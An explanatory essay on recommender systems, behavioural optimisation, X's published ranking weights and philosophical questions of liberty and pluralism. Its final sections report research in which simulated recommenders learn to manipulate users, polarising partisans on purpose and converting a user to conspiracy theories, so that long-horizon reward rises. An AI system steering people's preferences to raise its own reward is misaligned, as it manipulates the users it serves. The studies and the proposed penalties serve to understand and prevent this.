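# Recommender systems, behavioural optimisation, and human freedom and pluralism

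## What does it mean to optimise behaviour?

A recommender system is software that uses predictions about each user to select and order items for them from a larger stock. Video apps, music services, online shops and social networks all depend on such systems. Suppose a woman opens a video app to watch one four-minute clip on how to mend a dripping tap. When it ends, the app plays another on tiling a bathroom, then one about a man who restores old boats. By the time she next looks at the clock, an hour has passed. She enjoyed most of what she saw and could have closed the app at any time, but she hasn't mended the tap.

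The run of clips is her feed, the ordered stream of items that a recommender system shows a user. The system ranked the clips by predicting how much each would add to its objective, the quantity its builders have set it to increase. It based these predictions on her own past behaviour and that of people who behave like her. In apps funded by advertising, the objective tends to be based largely on engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and return visits. Her evening was a success in terms of viewing time, but the viewing record alone does not show whether it was a success for her.

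The choice of clips was only part of what kept her there. Each new clip started unless she stopped it, and the list never ended. Autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and default settings make up the platform design, meaning the features around the feed that shape how people use it. Feed and platform design together form a choice architecture, which is the way options are arranged and presented to someone choosing among them. Shops have one too, because goods have to be placed somewhere. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing costs much, so switching autoplay on or off by default is a nudge. *How Recommender Systems Exploit Affectability* (Romão, 2024) takes a narrower definition from the research literature, in which a nudge points towards choices that are in the interest of users and society. Without that condition,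 a push towards the next clip is as much a nudge as a push towards cycling to work.

Optimising behaviour means adjusting an environment, through measurement and repeated testing, so that people do more of a chosen thing. The definition leaves open who chooses that thing and whether it is good for anyone. It covers both a hospital that keeps moving its soap dispensers until more nurses wash their hands and a casino that keeps moving its slot machines until visitors gamble more.

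### From pigeons to A/B tests

The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the idea its experimental form. In what he called operant conditioning, the consequence of an animal's action makes the animal more or less likely to repeat it. In a 1971 profile in Time, he describes feeding a hungry pigeon the moment it makes a slight clockwise turn, then holding back food until it turns further. Within two or three minutes the bird walks a full circle, and within fifteen it walks a figure eight. Skinner also found that the timing of rewards matters. On a variable-ratio schedule, where a reward comes after an unpredictable number of attempts but at a steady average rate, an animal will keep responding through long stretches without reward. Skinner compared this to the way gambling keeps people playing.

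Two features of this work carry over to software. First, the experimenter needs only a record of what the pigeon does, with no theory of what it thinks or feels. Second, the control is probabilistic. As Romão stresses, Skinner held that surroundings seldom force an act and usually just make it more likely.

Skinner had already imagined a whole community run on these lines in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). Its founder, Frazier, calls his method "behavioral engineering". The community revises its code of conduct by experiment and trains children to follow it before they are six. Three- and four-year-olds receive a lollipop dusted with sugar, so that a single lick will show, and may eat it later only if they have left it alone. They learn to put it out of sight. Older children come home hungry from a long walk and have to stand for five minutes in front of steaming soup. Castle, a sceptical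 visitor, calls this "sadistic tyranny". Frazier answers that the children hardly mind and that they gain freedom from envy and frustration. Skinner himself believed that surroundings control people anyway, so someone had better plan the control. But the novel's narrator concludes that Frazier is working on faith, because ten years is too short for him to have tested most of these practices.

B. J. Fogg brought the project to computers. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1990s, by his own account, he ran the first series of experiments on how computers could change people's attitudes and behaviour, and he named the field "persuasive technology". He founded a laboratory for it in 1998. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that, in one early experiment, people did more work for a computer that flattered them. The laboratory drew openly on Skinner. Stanford mediaX's *Persuasion Through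 Mobile Devices and Operant Conditioning via Interactive Technology* describes a project in which the laboratory collected over 300 sounds, images and animations that could serve as rewards, and developed a way to assess how well each one reinforced behaviour. The applications were mostly wholesome, such as helping people drink more water, sleep better and move more. But Fogg also taught people who went on to Facebook and Google, and he consulted for large companies. His former students include Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram, and Tristan Harris, who became one of the best-known critics of such products.

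The A/B test turned persuasion from a craft into a routine. A company randomly shows some users the existing version of a page and others a changed version, then keeps whichever performs better on a chosen measure. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the change. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reported that companies including Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook, Google and Microsoft each ran more than 10,000 such experiments a year.

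A few lines of code can measurably change what people do. In 2008 a Microsoft employee suggested that the Hotmail link on the company's MSN home page should open in a new tab, leaving the home page open behind it. Microsoft tried this on about 900,000 British users. Among those who opened Hotmail, clicks on the home page rose by 8.9%, when most changes move engagement by less than 1%. A repeat with 2.7 million Americans gave similar results, and Microsoft made the change worldwide. The test is good evidence that the new tab caused the extra clicks, but much weaker evidence that people were better off, because a click counts the same whether the reader was glad to find the page still there or clicked out of idleness.

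Nobody needed to understand those readers, either. Kohavi and Thomke reported that only about 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing produce positive results, and that even experts often misjudge which ideas will work. A company that tests cheaply can tolerate this failure rate because it can discard the failures and accumulate the small gains. Changes of this kind raised Bing's revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year.

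The result then depends on the measure. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) call it the "overall evaluation criterion" in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments. They say that it must respond within the week or two that a test lasts, and that the company must have reason to believe it drives long-term goals. These requirements can conflict. Worse search results make people search again and click on more advertisements, so if Bing got worse, its share of searches and its revenue would both rise for a while, until people left. Bing's managers therefore chose to reduce the number of searches per task and increase the number of tasks that people brought to the site. This helps guard against a bad product, but it still measures how often people come back.

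A basic A/B test finds the version that works best on average, while a recommender system picks a different arrangement for each person. Elaine Rich built the earliest recommender system, Grundy, in 1979. It questioned readers, sorted them into types and suggested books to match. Most later systems rely largely on what people do.

### Liberty, autonomy and two kinds of pluralism

Complaints about the lost hour usually appeal to freedom, which can mean several things. Negative liberty, as Berlin described it in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), is the area within which a person can act unobstructed by others. Positive liberty is self-mastery, the power to direct one's life towards one's own purposes. Autonomy means governing one's life by reasons and values that are one's own. It overlaps with positive liberty, and some philosophers treat the two as the same. But according to the Stanford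 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom generally concerns the ability to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the act are independent and authentic.

*Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case similar to that of the woman and her tap. A driver who is addicted to smoking turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads, hurrying to reach a tobacconist before it shuts, and will miss a train to an important appointment as a result. The driver is free in the negative sense, because no one blocks any road, but not in the positive sense, because a craving that he or she would rather be rid of determines the route.

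The woman with the app has her negative liberty more or less intact. Her positive liberty depends on facts missing from the story. If she changed her mind about the tap and was content to watch boats, she had enough control over her evening. If she kept meaning to stop and did not, she was closer to the smoker. To judge her autonomy, we would also need to know how she came to want to keep watching, and whether she would stand by that wish if she knew its origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, addicted smokers can be autonomous people in general while lacking control over their smoking. A viewer who loses an hour to an app has, at most, a similar lack of control over one activity.

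Isaiah Berlin wrote in a footnote that the extent of a person's negative liberty depends partly on how easy or difficult each possibility is to realise, and on how far deliberate human acts open or close it. By that standard, a company that hides the "delete account" button under six menus takes away a little negative liberty, even though it forbids nothing. Defenders of platforms therefore need to show more than that users can leave.

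Berlin also warned reformers about the idea of self-mastery. It suggests a higher self that ought to rule a lower one, and rulers have used it to coerce people in the name of what they "really" want. Berlin allowed that forcing someone for their own good may sometimes benefit them, but he rejected the claim that the person has therefore chosen it. A designer who removes the boat videos from the woman's feed because her true self wants to mend the tap may be doing her a favour, but she has not chosen the change.

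Pluralism also has two senses, both of which are called "value pluralism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) uses the term in the stricter sense, for the claim that there are several distinct values, such as friendship, knowledge and liberty, which do not all reduce to one supervalue. This does not imply that every set of values is equally true. Political pluralism is a commitment to letting people pursue different reasonable conceptions of a good life. Berlin and others have based political pluralism on the claim about value, but a person can accept the first without the second. Someone who thinks that happiness is the only good may still want the state to tolerate many ways of life, perhaps because people tend to be happier when others leave them alone.

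Recommender systems raise different problems for value pluralists and political pluralists. A value pluralist will doubt that a single metric can capture everything that makes an evening worthwhile. A political pluralist can leave that question open and ask whether one company should choose the metric for people who disagree about how to spend their evenings. The philosophical literature on political pluralism is mainly about what governments may do, so a defender of the company can fairly ask for an argument that it also applies to private firms.

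### What the two sides disagree about

Defenders of recommender systems start by pointing out that there are far too many videos, songs and posts for anyone to look through, and that an unsorted pile is close to useless. Even Romão, a critic, accepts that sorting keeps the material usable. The woman found her clip on taps within seconds because software ranked it above a vast number of others. Any ranking favours some items, so every feed influences its users. A service that keeps wasting people's time also gives them a reason to leave, as Bing's managers recognised.

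Critics start with firms' commercial incentives. Shoshana Zuboff, whose work on "surveillance capitalism" Romão draws on, describes a market in predictions about people, made from records of what they do. People's variability limits how accurate these predictions can be, so a firm that profits from accuracy has some reason to make its users more predictable. If it also profits when users act in certain ways, it has a reason to get them to act that way. At the extreme, critics worry about what the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger call engineered determinism, a built environment that makes people fully predictable and programmable. However, the survey of psychology-based recommenders that Romão relies on found that current systems typically cannot control people's decision biases.

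Romão also asks the hardest question for the critics, which is what a feed violates if it leads people to act on tastes and beliefs they already hold. Romão answers that it violates their liberty, because the company has deliberately put them in a situation where the profitable act is more likely. As it stands, this answer is too broad, since it also applies to a baker who puts warm bread in the window. Some further feature must distinguish the feed from the bakery, perhaps its secrecy, its tailoring to one person's weaknesses, or its scale.

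The dispute mixes an empirical question (how strong is the influence?), a moral one (which influence is wrong?) and a political one (who decides?), and answering one does not answer the others. Fogg told MIT Technology Review that a pill-bottle cap that glows and plays music when a dose is due raises the share of patients who take their medicine from 50% to between 80% and 90%. If those figures hold, the influence is very strong, and most patients would presumably welcome it. Weak influence can still be objectionable. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that rarely sways any one person but reliably shifts a group, which could matter a good deal if the group were an electorate.

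The political question would remain even if the other two had reassuring answers. Berlin distinguished "Who governs me?" from "How far does government interfere with me?", and observed that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a great deal of personal freedom. Similarly, a company might run a feed that its users enjoy and that manipulates none of them, but they could still object that they have no say in its purpose.

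## How does a platform steer what people do?

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to study because it has published much of the code that ranks its main feed. It released a first version in March 2023. In January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X published a new system that runs on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. Its engineers had adapted the transformer from the language model Grok-1. X withheld the numbers that set how much each kind of reaction counts, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported. It added them in August, in a codebase roughly 10 to 15 times the previous size, according to a TechCrunch story carried by Slashdot.

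For every user, software gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user would react to each, combines those predictions into one score per post, ranks the posts by score and then adjusts the order. It records what the user does, and the company trains the next version of the prediction model on that record.

### From thousands of posts to thirty-five

In the notes to its code, X (2026) describes two main sources of candidate posts. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search through everyone else's posts. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and posts with high totals become candidates.

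Suppose the lists of numbers representing users and posts had only two entries, one for boats and one for politics. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a user at (0.9, 0.1) a score of 0.72 for a boat post at (0.8, 0) and 0.18 for a political post at (0.1, 0.9). Real lists are much longer (256 entries in a small version of the model that X released), and nobody labels the entries. The networks learn them from past behaviour.

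Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked. Facebook starts in much the same way. Meta's *Ranking and content* explains that the company collects recent posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups, leaves out those it has flagged for breaking its rules, and uses thousands of signals to predict what the user will find most interesting.

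For each remaining post, X's model estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply, repost it, click on it, follow or block its author, report it, and so on. It doesn't try to predict interest as such. The company's notes of May 2026 list 15 such actions, and outside readers have counted between 31 and about 60 predictions in later releases. X says it has removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant, so the model works from the user's past actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted close reading of the August code, reports that a few thousand candidates enter this process and 35 posts reach the screen.

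### What is a reply worth?

A feed needs an order, so the predictions have to become a single number. X multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Suppose a platform ranks two posts by the weighted chance that a user will like or reply to each. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B has a 4% chance of each. If a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44, so B ranks first. If both weights are 1, A ranks first, with 0.11 to B's 0.08. The posts tie when a reply has twice the weight of a like.

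The company can check its predictions of what users will do against what they go on to do, and correct them if they are wrong. It can't check the weights it gives to replies, likes and other actions in that way. A post may draw replies because it asks a good question or because it insults people, and someone has to decide how much replies are worth compared with likes. The engineer who chooses the weights is therefore making a value judgement, even if they think of it as tuning.

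Platforms also choose the weights for technical reasons. People like posts far more often than they reply, so replies would hardly affect the order without a larger weight. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found this explanation in the code. A company can also run A/B tests on several sets of weights and keep the set that brings people back most often, but somebody still makes a value judgement in deciding that the weights should serve return visits.

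X has changed the weight its recommendation algorithm gives to replies more than once. In the first formula it published in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The revised list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives a reply 13.5 and a like 0.5, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. In August 2026 the figures were 5 and 0.5, which made it worth 10. The models that predict these actions also changed, so the ratios show what X wanted more of, but they aren't enough to show how different the feeds looked.

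The weights keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a private user who reads each release, reports that the penalty for a predicted click on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in a release several months later. But only the ratios between weights affect the order that the sum produces, and the weight of a like had also risen, to 0.708. Measured in likes, the penalty fell from about 86 to 79, so the larger number does not show a crackdown on unwanted posts.

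The weights in these lists multiply the predicted chance that a particular user will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. Readers often confuse the two. A predicted report has a weight of −234, 468 times the size of the August weight for a like, and the claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. But the chance that a particular user will report a post is usually tiny. With the August weights, a 0.01% chance of a report takes 0.0234 off the score, slightly less than the 0.025 that a 5% chance of a like adds.

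Time spent looking at a post is a more troubling factor in ranking. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was pleased to find no sign of it in the 2023 formula. He argued that ranking by passive behaviour like this promotes trashy posts that people can't help staring at, even if they would never share them. The August 2026 code gives each predicted second a weight of 0.004. If the model's output is in plain seconds, a predicted half-minute of viewing adds 0.12 to a post's score, the same as a 24% chance of a like.

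Facebook made its best-known change to its ranking weights in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that, under the new weights, a like earned a post 1 point, a reaction emoji 5 and a substantial comment 30. In the same documents, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments. Meta disputed that its ranking rewarded division.

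The stated value was conversation between people who know each other, but quarrels raise the number of comments just as fast. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a similar confusion on X, where the feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. The finding comes from *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, by the Stanford-led team of Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026).

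### Changing the order again

After adding up a post's score, X adjusts it in several ways that have little to do with what the user is likely to do. The best-scoring post by any author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a floor of 25%. This prevents an author who posts eight times in a morning from filling the top of the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.

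To help new authors, the software can lift a post to around fifteenth place in the feed if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Without that, a new author's post might never get the reactions it needs to appear in the feed. Another step spreads out posts that are too similar. A separate set of rules then hides posts that X considers spam or too violent, with stricter checks on strangers than on accounts the user follows. X adds advertisements last, and may reorder the posts around them so that no advertisement appears next to something its buyer would dislike.

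These adjustments embody values as much as the weights do, and some protect users from the effects of the weights. By late 2026, X was also labelling posts that fish for replies, and its published description says that predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of a post with that label. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because one of its switches is not in the public code. X needs such a label because its formula rewards replies with attention, which gives authors a reason to provoke them.

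A multiplier in the ranking code is a poor guide to how many people will see a post. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan pointed out that the posts' audience might grow by more or less than that, because a higher-ranked post gets more reactions, which feed into later predictions.

### Training on its own results

A platform logs what its users do and trains its next model on that data. Narayanan judged this data much more important than the code. He argued that two systems with different code and the same data will behave more alike than two with the same code and different data.

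The log records people's reactions only to what the platform showed them. The woman who came for help mending a tap ended up watching a man restore boats. The system now has evidence that she watches boat videos, so it offers her more of them and gathers more evidence of the same kind. She might have liked choral music better, but the system can't learn this from the log until it shows her some. Platforms therefore set aside a few places for items whose appeal they don't yet know. This exploration gives up a little engagement now for better predictions later.

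Ordinary training also rewards a system only for the immediate reaction to each item it shows, and a misleading thumbnail gets plenty of clicks. In 2012 YouTube changed its ranking to favour viewing time over clicks because people were clicking on videos and then abandoning them, but viewing time for a single video is still an immediate reaction.

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the longer run of results that follow from its choices. It adds up present and future rewards, shrinking each later reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1:

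value = reward now + (discount × next reward) + (discount² × the one after) + ...

Suppose someone would watch clip A for 10 minutes and then leave, or watch clip B for 6 minutes and then another clip for 8. A recommender that maximises watch time with a discount factor of 0 counts only the first clip, so it chooses A. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values B at 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2 minutes and chooses B.

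Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google applied reinforcement learning to YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). Their main difficulty was that the logs came from earlier versions of the recommender, which had made different choices, so they reweighted the data. If the old system showed a certain video to 1 in 100 people in some situation and the new one would show it to 1 in 10, each recorded viewing counts ten times as much in training. They capped these multipliers because a few rare events could otherwise dominate. The method raised viewing time in live tests. A system rewarded for users' later behaviour can learn to avoid videos that attract clicks but don't hold users' interest, although it could also, in principle, increase its reward by changing what users want.

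Some newer systems drop the separate stages. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one built by Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Each video has a short code, and a single model generates the code of the next video, much as a language model generates the next word. A second model, trained on users' reactions, scores these suggestions and steers the first towards those with high scores. Kuaishou reported that OneRec handled about a quarter of requests on its two main apps and increased time spent on them by 0.54% and 1.24%. X's system falls in between, as a transformer makes the predictions but a published list of weights is used to combine them. When one model does everything, outsiders have no such list to inspect, and what the system favours depends on the reward the company trained it to maximise.

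### The features around the feed

Platforms use ranking to choose what people see next, and other design features to influence whether they continue. With autoplay, for example, viewers have to act to stop watching rather than to see another episode, so tiredness or indecision makes them more likely to keep watching. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues tested this by having some Netflix users turn autoplay off. Those users watched less each day and in shorter sessions (*An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, 2025).

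Endless scrolling removes a stopping point. The bottom of a page, like the end of a newspaper, gives readers a moment to ask whether to go on, but an endless feed loads more posts before they reach it. Many critics compare the next swipe to a pull on a slot machine. The comparison is partly apt, because good posts appear after an unpredictable number of swipes, much as Skinner's pigeons on a variable-ratio schedule got food after an unpredictable number of pecks. Nobody has to program this schedule into a feed, because posts vary in quality and the platform predicts imperfectly which ones a user will like.

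Notifications reach people who aren't using the product. A buzz or a red badge signals that something has happened, often without showing what, and the only way to find out is to open the app. After enough repetitions, the signal can lead people to open the app with little thought. Notifications also let the sender choose when people decide whether to look. Someone who meant to check messages after dinner now makes that decision at four in the afternoon, in the middle of something else.

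People tend to leave default settings alone because changing one takes effort, many never learn that the setting exists, and some take the default as advice. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Most people refused, although few had used the existing setting that limited tracking. The fact that these people had left tracking on was therefore very weak evidence that they wanted it.

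Visible counts of likes, views and followers affect readers and authors in different ways. For a reader, a high count is evidence that others found something worthwhile, which can lead the reader to like it too and push the count higher. In an experiment described in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single false upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote those comments, and the comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. For an author, the count is a reward of varying size that follows each post, so it can train people to produce whatever gets the most likes.

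Shopping platforms use similar techniques. In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) separates recommenders that aim at consumption, such as video feeds, from those that aim at transactions. Sun describes platforms in the second group that use cognitive biases, visual layout and artificial scarcity, such as time-limited offers, to increase sales.

### How tests choose the winners

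Platforms choose their weights and features by experimenting on their users, because old data don't show what people would have done with items they weren't shown. Researchers often test a new model on old data by hiding an item that a user clicked on and checking whether the model would have put it near the top. Sun reports that scores on these tests have a weak or even negative correlation with the results of live A/B tests.

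A team that wants more people to open an app might make five versions of the notification badge, which differ in colour, size and wording, and show each to a random 1% of users. If a red badge with a number on it gets the most people to open the app, that may be because red suggests urgency, an unexplained number makes people curious, or the badge is just easier to see. As with Microsoft's Hotmail link, nobody needs to find out which, and the next week the team can test where to put the badge.

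After thousands of rounds of selection, a product can fit its users' habits and weaknesses very closely without anyone having set out to exploit them. Breeders similarly turned wolves into sheepdogs without understanding genes. This makes blame harder to assign, since a designer can truthfully deny intending to make people check their phones forty times a day. The same process also selects for faster loading and clearer menus.

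The tests can also give wrong results. If a company tries 1,000 changes that have no effect, and accepts results that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 50 will appear to have an effect, and about half of those will look like improvements. On a social network, the two groups also affect each other. When a new button leads one group to send more messages, people in the other group receive them and reply, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Companies can reduce this problem by assigning whole clusters of friends to the same version. They can also withhold a change from a small group for months. X's code includes a mechanism for randomly withholding particular posts from particular viewers, though it was set to zero in August 2026.

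Long-term effects are the hardest to test. *Notifications: Why Less Is More*, published by Facebook's analysts in 2022, describes an experiment in which the company sent some people only the few notifications it thought they would value most. At first these people visited less often, so a two-week test would have counted against the change. Facebook kept the experiment going, and over the following year the loss in visits turned into a gain.

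## Could a recommender learn to change what people want?

Facebook's year-long notification experiment detected a slow change in people's habits. A recommender trained on results over a similarly long period might learn to make people easier to please. An objective has an influence incentive if it rewards a system for changing the user's preferences.

Suppose a feed shows a user one item per session. She has a 50% chance of clicking on item A, however often it appears. Her chance of clicking on item B starts at 40% and rises by 10 percentage points each time the feed shows it. A system that maximises the next click always shows A, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, so B never gets a chance to grow on her. Over five sessions A yields 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 expected clicks, while B yields more:

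0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 3.0

A system that maximises total clicks over five sessions therefore shows B. The two items are tied at 1.5 clicks each after three sessions, and B has the higher total from the fourth session on.

Whether this was good for her depends on whether we judge it by her original tastes or her new ones. By her original tastes, each of the five showings of B was worth 0.4, for a total of 2.0, which is worse than 2.5. After those showings, her chance of clicking on B has risen to 0.9. By these new tastes, the same five showings were worth 4.5, which is much better than 2.5. The calculation is the same whether B is chamber music or online poker.

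Software can also steer people without changing their tastes. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, study programs that learn from experience and whose reward depends on what a user does. Such a program can do this in four ways. It can trade (offer a video the user will enjoy), nudge (exploit a mental shortcut, such as the urge to share what others are sharing), deceive (use clickbait) or coerce (make the user sit through an advertisement first). They treat changes in belief and behavioural addiction as second-order effects, which may come from feedback loops that nobody intended. A program has an influence incentive when lasting changes like these raise its later reward.

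### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

A system may never act on an incentive that its objective contains. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system does it. In the two-item feed, showing B brings a gain over five sessions, but that incentive is hidden from a system that learns only from the next click.

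Engineers might rely on short-sighted training to keep such incentives hidden. Krueger and his co-authors tested whether a seemingly harmless change in training could reveal them. In one test, a program played repeated rounds against its past self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. A learner rewarded only for the current round should always defect, and ordinary learners did. The team then added an outer layer of training, which ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners then often cooperated, although each one's own training still counted only the current round. The outer layer had selected learners that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation.

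Something similar could happen at a company that trains recommenders only on users' immediate reactions, then keeps whichever version has the most active users after a month. The monthly selection would favour any model that happened to change users in ways that kept more of them active.

The team also built a toy news recommender. Showing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. With the outer layer, predictions became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the make-up of the audience shifted faster. Typically, the audience ended up consisting of a single type of user. A recommender can become more accurate by driving away people who are hard to predict, even if nobody's tastes change. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so the finding is only that the outer layer made them larger or faster.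 This happened only once accuracy passed about 60%.

Context swapping, a possible remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it can't benefit from changes it has made. The remedy worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) traces the incentive through a causal chain in which a recommendation affects a user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks produce reward. The system does not need to represent the opinions. The paper gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who each click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their logs are identical, but their next clicks will differ,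 and training can find recommendations that change those later clicks without anyone having modelled why.

By their definition, user tampering is learnable if a system can increase its expected reward by influencing the user's opinions. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't change preferences. This definition doesn't depend on what the software intends. On a live platform, though, nobody can train the comparison system, because that would require users whose preferences recommendations couldn't change.

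Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a recommender chose 30 articles in a row for a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side made partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can deepen polarisation, and they admit that their version is greatly simplified.

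The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the run, it tried out left-wing and centrist articles to find out what sort of user it had. In the next quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It then spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise centrists, so it showed them what they liked.

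A much cruder system, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one, earned about as much reward. So tampering wasn't necessary for good results, even in a simulation designed to reward it. But when the researchers retrained their recommender several times, it learned much the same tampering strategy each time. If that held on real platforms, a company couldn't assume that training would produce a harmless policy just because one existed.

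### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could predict such changes before releasing a recommender and train it to avoid them. In their simulation, each user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Tastes changed according to an economic model in which people drift towards tastes they expect their surroundings to satisfy. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were in either of two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose tastes had moved there.

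The team compared short-sighted recommenders with ones trained by reinforcement learning over a longer horizon. As a baseline for how tastes would have changed anyway, they used a feed that picked items at random. The long-horizon system moved users' tastes far from where they started and made them more alike. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

The team then trained penalised versions. These earned reward for engagement, as before, but also for showing items that users would have liked with their original tastes, and items they would have liked after the random feed. The scores were as follows:

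| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By tastes after a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its choices were worth nothing when judged by users' original tastes. The penalised systems' high totals are less impressive than they look, because those systems were trained to maximise the total. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon system lowered engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Companies would be hard to persuade to accept such a loss when one of them, Kuaishou, reports a 1% rise in viewing time as a success. But the users were simulated, so the result gives little indication of how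 much engagement a real platform would lose.

Real companies can't observe tastes directly, so the team trained a neural network on the simulated users' past choices to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. The network correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it made the unpenalised one look safer than it was. Judged by the tastes users would have had after a random feed, the unpenalised system scored −1.09, but the network estimated its score at 2.05.

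The results so far all come from simulations, and Carroll's team chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The live tests of reinforcement learning on YouTube can't show whether this happens, since viewing time rises whether a system finds better videos or makes people easier to satisfy. Evidence that a feed changed its users' views wouldn't be enough to establish an influence incentive either, because a feed can change views without being rewarded for it. Researchers would need to show that training favoured the change because it increased the system's reward.

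### Whose tastes should count?

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The goal of training is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises expected total reward, and the reward function stays the same throughout.

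Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a variable θ (theta) for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The quantity to maximise becomes:

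total = sum over all steps of R_θ(state, action, next state)

The formula doesn't specify which θ to use when scoring each step. In the two-item feed, θ is the user's current taste for B, and scoring each step by the first, current or last value of θ gave scores of 2.0, 3.0 and 4.5, respectively. When no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have, the paper calls the problem "normatively ambiguous".

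Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want his feed to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each later one +100. The total is zero after the second and positive from the third. A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings, each made at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

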